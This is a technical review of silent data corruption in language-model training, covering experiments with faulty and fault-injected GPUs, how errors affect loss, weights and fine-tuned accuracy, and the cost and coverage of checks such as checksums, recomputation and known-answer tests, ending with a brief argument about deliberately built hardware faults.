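Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, ran the most detailed experiment with real faults. A cloud provider gave them temporary access to 15 nodes that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using the same data in the same order. Like Adept, they ran the jobs deterministically, and they confirmed that all the healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

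An early error affects everything the node calculates afterwards, so a comparison at the end of training can't distinguish new errors from the effects of old ones. The researchers therefore corrected the faulty node at different intervals.

| What they compared | When they corrected the faulty node | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| The output of each submodule | After every submodule | 4,500 steps |
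| The gradient | After every step | 2,500 steps |
| The model as it developed | Never | 2,500 steps |

The submodules are attention blocks, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. The two kinds alternate in a language model. The model had the same design as Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, but the submodule test used only half of its layers.

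### How many numbers were wrong, and by how much

The output of a submodule is a large table of numbers, or elements. The mismatch frequency is the share of elements that differ from those on the healthy node. The mismatch severity is the average relative error of the elements that differ:

severity = average of |faulty − correct| / |correct|.

If the correct outputs are 2, 4, 5 and 10 and the faulty node gives 2, 6, 5 and 10, the frequency is 0.25 and the severity is 0.5.

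Error rates varied widely between nodes. On node 11, an average of 2.9 percent of the elements in the forward pass of the attention blocks were wrong. Nodes 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this test. Node 15 made errors only in the backward pass, about five in the whole run, judging by its layer-by-layer figures. On most nodes the errors came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results. Nodes 10 and 11 had their highest error rates in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the extra load when a job starts.

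Some of the errors were very large relative to the correct values. The worst severity on node 9 was about 10 trillion. The node may not have produced huge numbers, though, because the severity formula divides by the correct value, which can be close to zero.

These measurements probably understate the errors in normal training. To compare and correct the outputs, the nodes had to stop and exchange data after every submodule, so the accelerators were less busy and made fewer errors. Node 14 rarely made an error under this procedure, but when the researchers corrected the node only once per step, its gradient was wrong at every step.

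### The effect on one gradient

For the second comparison, the researchers calculated how large the error in the gradient was relative to the gradient itself. If g_j is the correct gradient at step j and g'_j is the faulty node's gradient, the worst-case noise-to-signal ratio is

max_j ‖g'_j − g_j‖ / ‖g_j‖,

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements of g. For example, a correct gradient of (3, 4) has a size of 5. If the faulty node gives (3, 4.25), the error has a size of 0.25, and the ratio is 5 percent.

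The highest ratio of error to gradient was 5.1 percent, on node 11. Nodes 1 and 14 reached 3.7 percent, and the other twelve stayed below 2 percent. An error of 5.1 percent can change the gradient's direction by no more than about 3 degrees.

A large training run would dilute such an error further. The faulty node in this experiment trained the whole model. If it had held one of 100 copies, averaging the gradients would have reduced a 5.1 percent error to about 0.05 percent.

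### Weights that drift while the loss stays normal

When the researchers stopped correcting the faulty nodes, the loss stayed almost identical to the healthy node's throughout pre-training, so an engineer watching only the loss would have seen nothing wrong. But the weights moved steadily further from those of the healthy model.

Node 13 made no errors that affected the weights until about step 450, when its model began to drift quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some nodes had made errors millions of times as often as others in the submodule test.

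Ma and colleagues suggest that an error only starts the drift. If the drift were the sum of all the errors, the worst nodes should have drifted much faster. Once two models differ slightly, they compute slightly different gradients from the same data, which makes them differ more at the next step. Suppose the difference doubles every 20 steps at first. A model whose initial error is a million times smaller than another's then needs 20 more doublings, or 400 more steps, to drift as far. After that, both models drift in much the same way, so the size of the original error hardly matters.

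Node 13 is the best evidence for this explanation, because its model began to drift like the others as soon as an error occurred. The error rates are weaker evidence, since the researchers measured them in a different test that suppressed errors. They could have tested the idea directly by changing one number once on a healthy node and watching the weights, but they report no such test.

### Fine-tuning and the run that ended at zero

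Different weights don't necessarily make a worse model, since two healthy runs also end with different weights if they process the data in a different order. To judge the effect of the errors, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more for a particular task.) They compared the answers of the models trained on each faulty node with those of the model trained on the healthy node. As a baseline, they also compared two runs on the healthy node that shuffled the data with different random seeds.

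Training on six tasks across 15 faulty nodes gave 90 runs. In 28 of them, the model gave exactly the same answers as the model trained on the healthy node. In another 60, some answers differed, but the accuracy was similar. Of those 60, 32 scored higher than the healthy node's model, 27 scored lower and one scored the same. This is roughly what we would expect if the errors only sent training along a different path.

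On each task, the scores mostly moved in the same direction. All ten of these models scored lower than the healthy one on CosmosQA, a reading test, and all nine scored higher on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Changing the seed on the healthy node moved both scores in the same directions. The original healthy run therefore probably scored high on CosmosQA and low on ScienceQA by chance.

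Ma and colleagues conclude that faulty hardware changed no more answers than a new seed did, but their ScienceQA results are an exception. There, the new seed changed 14.6 percent of the answers, while six faulty nodes changed more, ranging from slightly above that to 21.5 percent on node 9. The models trained on those six nodes still scored higher than the model trained on healthy hardware. The comparison used only one alternative seed, so it isn't clear how many answers a change of seed alone can affect.

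The remaining two runs, both on node 6, ended with zero accuracy, one on CosmosQA and the other on RACE, another reading test. The model had scored 56 and 74 percent on these tests before fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored well above zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving answers in a usable form.

| Node | Wrong elements per million (attention, forward pass) | Worst severity | Worst gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
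|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 1.01 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 9 | 11 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 4,780 | 1,120 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 28,900 | 7,680 | 5.1% | 90.6% |

Node 6's errors in the other tests were rare and fairly small, so those tests would not have identified it as the most dangerous node. Node 11 made errors about 17 million times as often, yet it produced a good model.

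The timing of the errors seems to have mattered more. On CosmosQA, the loss spiked suddenly on nodes 4, 6 and 7. The spikes on nodes 4 and 7 came in the middle of the run, and the models recovered. The spike on node 6 came near the end, and the damage was severe, but an engineer watching the loss could have seen it and gone back to a checkpoint.

The pre-training runs had no loss spikes, but they were short. The researchers set the learning rate to follow a 100,000-step schedule but stopped after 2,500 steps, most of them warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises to its full value. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of errors over a months-long run, or about how an error would spread across many nodes.

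### Why the training settings matter

In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), from the same Amazon group, later tested 12 faulty nodes with different training settings. They trained a smaller model for 5,000 steps and counted a node as clearly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5 percent above a healthy node's.

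| Learning rate | β2 | Final loss on a healthy node | Worst faulty node | Nodes clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Training failed | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |

With the usual settings (top row), the errors made almost no difference. They did much more harm with a high learning rate or a high β2, settings that also made training less stable on healthy hardware. The highest learning rate gave the best result on the healthy node, so a developer might well choose the setting at which faults are most dangerous.

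β2 controls how long the optimizer remembers past gradients. Most of these experiments used Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each parameter:

m = β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

Here g is the new gradient. The optimizer then moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v.

Suppose β1 is 0.9, a parameter's gradients normally vary around zero with a size of about 1, and a fault produces a single gradient of 1,000. With β2 at 0.95, the parameter moves in the wrong direction by about 6 times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps. The average v jumps to 50,000 and takes about 210 steps to return almost to normal. Until then, the parameter responds too weakly to the correct gradients that follow. With β2 at 0.999, the parameter moves by about 32 times the learning rate, and v takes about 6,900 steps to recover. This may partly explain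 why faults did more harm with a high β2. Pei and colleagues suggest another reason, that a high β2 leads training into regions where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss.

Developers usually limit the damage from extreme gradients by clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its overall size is too large. But a single wrong element can dominate the direction of the clipped gradient. Pei and colleagues also tried limiting each element separately. A strict fixed limit stopped training from failing but raised the loss on healthy hardware. A limit based on each parameter's recent gradients worked better, though it did not prevent every loss spike.

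The effect also depended on when the errors occurred. The run that failed had the highest learning rate, and it failed after a loss spike at around step 2,000. When the researchers trained a model on a healthy node for the first 2,000 steps and then moved it to faulty nodes, the worst final loss was only 0.05 percent too high. Warm-up had ended at step 1,750, so errors during warm-up may have made the first model fragile in a way that showed only later. In another test, which started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000, models trained on five of the faulty nodes still did clearly worse, although training over the same steps was smooth on healthy hardware.

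Finally, a larger model can trigger faults that a smaller one does not. One node made no errors while training the standard model, but the loss became NaN when it trained a model with much wider layers. Skipping the steps that produced a NaN did not save the training run, because the gradients had already begun to grow out of control. A trial run with a small model can therefore miss a faulty node that would make a large model's training fail.

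### From single errors to a permanently faulty GPU

Fault injection allows many more experiments than testing a handful of borrowed nodes. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He's 2023 thesis at the University of Chicago, describes over 2.9 million experiments on neural networks in training. Some of these had appeared that year in a paper with Google engineers. Some faults quickly caused a crash or a NaN. Others had delayed effects, which the thesis calls latent outcomes, such as a slow fall in accuracy after a single injected error. The networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the study is mainly useful for showing that the damage from a fault can be delayed.

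Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, injected one-time errors into forward results, gradients and the optimizer's running averages while training language models. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, report that the study used more than 300,000 runs and 5,000 hours of computing. That is roughly a minute per run, long enough to see a crash but probably too short to see slow damage.

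The *LLM-PRISM* experiments modelled a GPU that stays faulty, and each lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated gates stuck at 0 or 1 in the detailed design of the company's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. For example, a fault in a matrix-multiplication unit flipped the same bit in small square patches of a table, while a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row.

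They then reproduced these patterns while training two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 real H100s, one of which the software treated as faulty. The fault's probability of causing an error at each step was fixed within a run and ranged from 0.001 to 1 across runs. The researchers completed 7,664 runs in three number formats: bfloat16; FP16, which has fewer exponent bits and more fraction bits than bfloat16; and FP8, which has eight bits in total.

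The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A fault-free model reached a perplexity of 28.54. Repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1 percent, so they counted only larger differences as a change.

| Format (smaller model) | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Run crashed |
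|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

When researchers injected faults into training, errors in up to 1 percent of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. The effect began at 5 percent. With a fault at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was still 28.58, but one run in twenty produced a far worse model, with a perplexity above 192. These results don't show how likely each outcome is with a real faulty GPU, because they depend on how often the researchers made the fault appear.

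Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its surviving models varied the least, but it also had the most crashes. For a developer worried about hidden damage, a crash may be the better outcome because it is visible. The researchers attribute the pattern to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, but that can't explain bfloat16, which has a much wider range than FP16. A more likely reason is that FP16 numbers can't exceed 65,504, so an error may stay small enough for the run to continue with bad weights, while an error in bfloat16 can be far larger.

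In all three formats, the harm depended on where the error occurred. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, because the system averages those gradients across GPUs before using them. Errors in forward results, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to the previous layer, affected the faulty GPU's own calculation before any averaging. At high error rates, about 60 percent of runs with these errors crashed. Faults that began earlier in training also did more damage.

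In some runs the loss looked normal while the weights moved away from the fault-free model's, as in the Amazon and Harvard experiment. But here the drift depended on the error rate. The weights stayed close to the fault-free ones when errors occurred in up to 0.5 percent of steps, and drifted steadily at 1 percent and above. This fits poorly with the idea that any small error is enough to start the same divergence. The injected errors may have been large enough to contribute much of the distance themselves.

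The researchers also tested the larger model on two language tests. Models whose perplexity had recovered, or had never visibly changed, scored lower than fault-free ones. This is the most direct evidence that faults can do lasting harm without a visible change in perplexity. However, the researchers don't report how much scores vary between fault-free models, so it's hard to tell whether the faults caused the lower scores or whether they are normal variation.

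### When the smaller disturbance does more harm

Xia and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments on one-time errors. They measured how far the loss rose above that of a fault-free run at its worst moment, and how far above it remained at the end:

D_max = max_t (L_fault(t) − L_clean(t))

D_final = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T)

L is the loss, t is any step from the first error onward, and T is the last step. They divided both results by the largest difference they saw between fault-free runs, so a value above 1 exceeds ordinary variation.

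Researchers trained two models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and corrupted 100,000 numbers in one submodule's output at 1 percent of the training steps. The errors that raised the loss most at first often did not leave it highest at the end. Large disturbances in the feed-forward blocks, for instance, mostly faded as training continued. The errors with the largest final effect were in two parts of attention, the queries and keys, and raised the loss only slightly at first.

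An attention block compares the query for one word with the keys for others to decide how much weight to give each of them, then uses those weights to combine a third set of numbers, the values. A function called softmax forces the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1. Even a wildly wrong query therefore produces weights in the normal range, but the model may be combining information from the wrong words. Later calculations contain no extreme numbers, and the gradients train the model on the wrong combination. An error in one of the values has no such limit and can produce an obviously extreme output.

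In the backward pass, errors did similar damage almost everywhere, and their effect depended on the exponent of the gradient they hit. Flipping bit j of the exponent multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. Gradients are usually small, so more of their exponent bits are 0 and more flips enlarge them.

This suggested a simple protection, which is to multiply the loss by 2^15. Every gradient becomes 2^15 times larger, and the program can divide by the same number before it updates the parameters. For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has a bfloat16 exponent field of 107, or 01101011 in binary, and flipping the fifth bit from the right would multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 122, or 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536, so the parameter receives almost no update from it instead of a huge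 wrong one.

Xia and colleagues combined this scaling with two checks, one that calculates the queries and keys twice and another that looks for abnormal growth elsewhere in the forward pass. They tested the combination on two larger models.

| Model and protection | Final rise in loss, 10 wrong numbers at a time | Final rise in loss, 100,000 wrong numbers at a time | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
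| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 0.017 | Training failed | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, all three measures | Almost none | 0.0006 | 1.65% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, none | 0.023 | Training failed | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B, all three measures | Almost none | 0.0006 | 6.76% |

The scaling provided most of the protection against the smaller errors. By itself, it cut the final rise in Llama's loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. The check for abnormal growth caught only 17 of 48 small errors in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen. A detector developed by Yu and colleagues barely helped with small errors, but Xia and colleagues had not trained it for these two models, so the comparison may be unfair.

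The results probably make both the danger and the protection look greater than they would be on real hardware. The researchers flipped four random bits in each corrupted 16-bit number, so about a quarter of these numbers had an error in the highest exponent bit. The defective processors at Alibaba mostly made much smaller errors. When a check flagged an error, the system repeated the step with no errors injected, so the second attempt was always right, whereas a defective chip might make the same error again or a different one.

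### Whether training absorbs the errors

Training can correct a single error, but a constant one can shift where a parameter settles. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter w and equals w²/2, so the gradient is w and the best value is 0. If a single error moves the parameter to 0.05, later gradients pull it back. With a learning rate of 0.01, less than 1 percent of the displacement is left after 500 steps. But if a faulty circuit adds 0.05 to every gradient, the parameter settles at −0.05, where the true gradient and the error cancel, and stays there as long as the fault lasts. Errors that are positive as often as negative would mostly cancel out.

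Real models also have many combinations of weights that give almost the same loss. If an error moves the model from one such combination to another, no gradient pulls it back, and the move may do no harm. Weights that drift while the loss stays normal are therefore good evidence that errors have changed the model, but not that they have made it worse.

Further training can't correct a parameter that an error has turned into NaN, so the developer has to restore an earlier copy of the model. After a loss spike, the model may recover within a few hundred steps, as it did on nodes 4 and 7, or the run may end before it does.

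There is fairly strong evidence that stable training absorbs most rare or small errors. Training on real faulty nodes barely changed the loss, and models fine-tuned on those nodes scored about as well as models fine-tuned on healthy ones in 88 of 90 runs. The *LLM-PRISM* results agree for faults that appear in up to 1 percent of steps. In Google's Gemini 2.5 run, replays confirmed a fault in only about 0.015 percent of steps, although that count excludes errors too small to look suspicious. Many injection experiments use much higher rates. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) say in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that their rates exceed those reported from production, and they call their experiments stress tests.

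The evidence for hidden, lasting damage comes mainly from experiments that injected frequent or severe faults. In those experiments, some models finished training without crashing but were clearly worse, and some errors in queries and keys left the loss too high long after they occurred. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a hint of such damage in production. It mentions silent corruption that engineers detected by evaluating the model, which suggests that the training metrics were not enough to reveal it.

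None of the experiments can rule out small losses of ability in a large model. The longest pre-training on real faulty hardware lasted 5,000 steps, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. To detect a lasting loss as small as 1 percent in a particular skill, researchers would have to train several models on faulty hardware and several on healthy hardware with different seeds, and compare the groups on tests of that skill. For a frontier model, even one extra run would be extremely expensive.

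## Which checks catch wrong arithmetic during training

To find wrong arithmetic during a run, a check needs something to compare the results with. The program can compare the loss and gradient with those of recent steps, compare a matrix product with a checksum, or repeat a calculation on the same chip or another one. Between jobs, an operator can also run calculations with known answers.

### Comparing a step with the steps before it

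Monitoring the loss and the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute and catches NaNs and large spikes. It misses errors that leave the loss normal, as most did on the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues tested.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao of TU Berlin, looks for a more sensitive signal that still takes little compute. Altenbernd and colleagues trained small Llama-type models on a single GPU and injected faults into its matrix-multiplication instructions. They flipped a bit in an input just before the instruction ran and restored it afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong. The visible signs depended on where the fault occurred.

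| Faulty calculation | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Forward pass, some matrix products | Occasional small loss spikes that disappeared immediately |
| Forward pass, attention scores before the softmax | Largest score between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20 |
| Backward pass | Gradient norm of 100 to 10^19, or infinity, instead of about 2 |

Attention scores normally change smoothly, so the researchers consider a sudden jump in them strong evidence of corruption. Spikes in the loss or gradient norm also occur in healthy training.

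Gradient clipping multiplies the gradient by the maximum allowed norm divided by the actual norm, so an infinite norm makes this multiplier zero. The whole batch then contributes nothing to the update, and the optimizer continues in the direction of its past gradients. In a data-parallel run, one faulty accelerator could waste a step's work on thousands of others.

Because a gradient does harm only through the update it causes, the detector watches the size of the updates. For each group of parameters, it calculates the root mean square of the changes the optimizer makes, and takes the largest result, R. It raises an alarm if

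ΔR > μ / (α × √ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average change during warm-up, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm. The setting α controls the sensitivity. With α at 0.05, as in the main experiments, ΔR has to exceed 20 times its average if the gradient norm rises by 1, but only twice its average if the norm rises by 100. A NaN or infinite norm always raises an alarm. After an alarm, the program repeats the last step.

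The researchers tested this over 10,000 training steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps.

| Parameters | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults, detection and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1 percent or less and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. With a higher α, it caught more of the injected faults but caused more unnecessary recomputation.

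This test was favourable to the detector because the researchers injected faults only into the two backward-pass calculations where faults did the most damage. They also switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always right. In their earlier experiments, forward-pass faults did not raise the gradient norm, so the detector would probably miss many of them.

Xia and colleagues tested the same detector on errors they injected themselves. For small errors in their Llama model, the detector reduced the final rise in loss from 0.017 to 0.011, while a monitor for loss spikes made no difference. The detector also slowed training by 12 percent, over ten times the slowdown originally reported, possibly because the implementation or training setup differed.

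### A checksum for a matrix product

There is a cheap way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. If C = AB, each entry of C is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik × B_kj.

Adding the entries in column j gives

Σ_i C_ij = Σ_k (Σ_i A_ik) × B_kj.

The sum in brackets is a column sum of A, so the column sums of C must equal A's column sums multiplied by B.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its column sums are (62, 72). The column sums of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by B gives

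(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).

If a fault changes the 50 to 51, the second column of C adds up to 73 instead of 72, and the check fails.

The same method works for rows. The row sums of C should be (41, 93), but the fault changes the second one to 94. The wrong entry must be in the second row and second column and 1 too high, so the program can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

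Checking a matrix product with a checksum is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes n³ multiplications, while the checksum takes n². For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications for the product and 17 million for the check. The real overhead is higher because the chip also has to read the numbers from memory and add them up.

The checksum can also catch an error that repeats exactly. Suppose a multiplier always computes 4 × 8 as 33. The last entry of C is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8, so it comes out as 51 instead of 50, and repeating the multiplication gives 51 again. The checksum calculation never multiplies 4 by 8, so it still gives 72 and exposes the error.

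When column sums are used to check a matrix product AB, they still match if an earlier fault has already changed A or B. Errors within a column can also cancel out, and calculations such as softmax need a different kind of check.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

The example uses whole numbers, so the two sums match exactly. In training, rounding usually makes them differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the program has to accept differences up to some limit.

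Suppose a column of C has 1,000 entries between 256 and 512. In this range, bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so rounding changes each entry by up to 1. These changes partly cancel, but their sum is typically about 18. If the program allows a difference of up to 18, it will flag about a third of correct columns.

Allowing a difference of 91 would cut false alarms to fewer than one per million columns. But a program that checked 400 products with 4,096 columns each would still get about one false alarm, and it would usually miss an error of 50 in a single entry, even though 50 is at least a tenth of the correct value. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

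### The checksum test on faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues tested a checksum on their real faulty nodes while training an eight-layer model. They checked all linear layers in both the forward and backward passes, using the row version of the checksum. It reports an error if

‖Cw − A(Bw)‖∞ > k × u × ‖A‖∞ × ‖B‖∞.

Here w is a column of ones, so Cw contains the row sums of C. The left side is the largest mismatch, and the norms on the right allow a larger mismatch for larger matrices. The chip adds k products for each entry, and u is the relative rounding unit of the number format.

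The proof behind this limit assumes that k × u is at most 0.01. With k = 4,096, the product is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format float32 but 32 in bfloat16. The researchers therefore trained in float32. When they tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

In float32, the check raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 faulty nodes, node 14, and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that it had neither high precision (the share of alarms that are real) nor high recall (the share of real errors that raise an alarm), but they give no figure for either. The check clearly caught about 7 percent of the faulty nodes, but this doesn't give its recall for individual errors, because some nodes may have made few or no errors during the test.

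The paper offers three explanations for the checksum's poor results. The errors may have been small enough to fall within the tolerance. Running the check also kept the accelerators less busy, which may have made errors rarer. The errors may also have occurred outside matrix multiplication, where this checksum can't detect them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation matters most. It is good evidence against relying on this checksum but weaker evidence against checksums in general.

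### Better results from later checksums

*ATTNChecker* protects the matrix products in attention with checksums. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it while fine-tuning four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on four A100 GPUs. They injected faults by replacing numbers at random positions with infinity or NaN, or by flipping the highest bit to produce an extremely large value. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the method can detect and correct such errors in attention with modest overhead.

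These errors are the easiest for a checksum to find because they are far larger than any rounding error. So the result doesn't contradict the test on faulty nodes, where many errors may have been too small to detect. When Xia and colleagues tried *ATTNChecker* on their own injected errors, it hardly changed how much small errors raised the final loss. It also slowed training by 8 percent on one model and 37 percent on the other. *ATTNChecker* protects only attention, and they also injected errors into other parts of the model.

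The best evidence from real faults comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while training continues. When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it usually adds up the products in float32 and rounds only the total to bfloat16. AEGIS reduces the rounding problem by calculating its checksum before this final rounding, using numbers the GPU already has. Between 256 and 512, float32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, compared with 2 in bfloat16.

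The researchers injected errors to compare float32 and bfloat16 checksums. The float32 checksum caught 98 percent of errors that were as large as the typical float32 checksum difference in a healthy run. The bfloat16 checksum reached that rate only when errors were about 10,000 times larger.

AEGIS also has a checksum for the backward pass of attention. The softmax weights for each word add up to 1, so when the GPU uses them to divide a gradient, the total should not change. For example, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a gradient of 10 becomes 2, 3 and 5. If a fault changes the last weight to 0.6, the parts add up to 11 instead of 10.

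During training, AEGIS raises the tolerance for both checksums after a suspicious result and gradually lowers it again if no more appear. It keeps the numbers needed to repeat part of the suspicious calculation, then repeats that part when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports an error only if the two results differ in at least one bit, which filters out most false alarms from rounding.

### Repeating a calculation on the same chip

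AEGIS gets some of its second results with almost no extra computation, because training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical in deterministic training. This comparison requires no tolerance and covers operations that the matrix checksum can't.

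In 35 million GPU-hours of production training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused visible training failures. Comparing repeated calculations found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found six. This is some evidence that many errors in the 15-node test occurred outside matrix multiplication, but ByteDance calculated checksums only for a sample of operations, so the checksums had fewer chances to find a fault.

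The total works out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Silent corruption interrupted Llama 3's training once per 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance's rate is probably higher partly because AEGIS also counts errors that don't stop the job, but ByteDance's GPUs and earlier screening may also have differed.

The production system slowed training by 0.86 percent, while checking every matrix multiplication slowed it by up to 2.6 percent in separate tests. Lei and colleagues also looked for missed faults by replaying whole training tasks and investigating unexpected failures. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover, and they acknowledge that others may remain undetected.

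Every reported incident was intermittent, even when the GPU ran the same program again. This is weak evidence that GPUs rarely repeat an error exactly, because AEGIS confirms an error only when two results from the same GPU differ. If a GPU repeated an error exactly, AEGIS would classify the checksum alarm as rounding error. Checking alarms on another GPU would catch such errors.

*SpareTrain*, a system by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), goes further and runs every operation twice. Like AEGIS, it uses the repeated forward calculations that training already includes, and it does the remaining repetitions when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 H200 GPUs, it slowed training by 3 to 14 percent compared with an unprotected run, and it processed 12 to 35 percent more work in the same time than simply doing everything twice. These figures don't measure how many real faults the system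 catches. In principle, it can catch any error, however small, that appears in only one of the two runs.

### Repeating a calculation on another chip

Repeating a calculation on a second chip can reveal an error that the first chip would make again. The simplest arrangement would do all the work on two sets of chips, which doubles the hardware needed. Ma and colleagues propose a version that needs less hardware, with only one extra copy of the model. At each step, the extra copy repeats the work of one of the others, and the program compares the two copies' gradients.

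If a run has 100 copies, adding one more increases the hardware by about 1 percent and lets the extra copy check each of the others once every 100 steps. A chip that makes an error at every step would be found within 100 steps. A chip that errs randomly at one step in 1,000 would take about 100,000 steps to find on average, because the extra copy catches an error only if it is checking that chip when the error happens. Ma and colleagues don't report a trial of this method.

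Google's replay system and ByteDance's SDCHunter save computing by repeating work only after something looks wrong, but finding the defective chip can still take a lot of computing if its errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding one defective GPU by repeatedly replaying the training job takes about 3 percent of the computing needed for a full training run if the error appears in 1 percent of steps. If it appears in 0.01 percent of steps, they estimate that the search takes nearly three times as much computing as the whole run.

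### Tests with known answers

An operator can test hardware before and after a training job to avoid slowing the job down. Meta's Fleetscanner does this for servers, while Ripple runs short tests alongside live work. The cloud provider that lent its nodes to Ma and colleagues tests them on installation and again whenever a customer returns them. The tests stress the computing units and the communication between chips, then run a small training job and compare the results with answers calculated in advance.

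These tests can catch a repeatable error only if they trigger it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose matrix multiplications went wrong only for inputs in certain ranges. On eight machines with known faults, the manufacturer's tests took hours and caught two, while AEGIS caught all eight over ten training runs. The comparison favours AEGIS because all eight machines had passed stress tests before ByteDance used them for training, but it does show that AEGIS can find real faults that ordinary screening misses.

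A reboot can also hide a fault from these tests. One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but its errors returned a month later.

### When every chip makes the same error

If a design error made every chip in a cluster compute 4 × 8 as 33, comparing the results from two chips would show no difference. The matrix checksum could still reveal the error because it reaches the expected sums through different multiplications. A known-answer test could also reveal it if the answers came from a different chip design or an independent calculation.

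Repeating the work on a different type of chip would also help, but this comparison would need a tolerance too, because different designs may round differently.

| Check | Added cost | One faulty chip | Error that leaves the loss normal | Same error on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | Almost none | Catches large errors | Rarely catches it, through the gradient norm | Catches only large errors |
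| Size of updates | About 1%; 11–12% in tests by Xia and colleagues | Catches large errors in the backward pass | Sometimes catches it before the loss rises | May raise an alarm, but recomputation repeats the error |
| Matrix checksum in float32 | Up to 2.6%, including AEGIS's other checks | Catches errors above the tolerance in matrix products | Catches it within the same limits | Can catch it if confirmation doesn't rely on the same type of chip |
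| Recomputation on the same chip | 3–14% for every operation | Catches intermittent errors | Catches it if intermittent | Misses it if the error repeats |
| Recomputation on another chip | About 1% to check one copy in 100; about 100% to check all | Catches errors in the work it repeats | Catches it in the work it repeats | Misses it unless the chips have different designs |
| Known-answer tests between jobs | Up to several hours out of service | Catches faults that the test triggers | Catches it if the test triggers the fault | Catches it if triggered and the answers are independent |

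## What accidental faults show about deliberate ones

The record of accidental faults suggests an argument about datapath trojans:

1. Defective chips pass the factory's tests.
2. They then make errors unnoticed, and operators find them mainly through the damage they cause.
3. Someone who builds a fault on purpose can design it to cause less visible damage.
4. A deliberate fault could therefore stay hidden for at least as long as an accidental one.

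The fleet studies measured accidental faults, so anything they suggest about deliberate ones is an inference. Their data show how much the usual tests and alarms miss, which helps in judging a trojan only where it would face the same tests and alarms.

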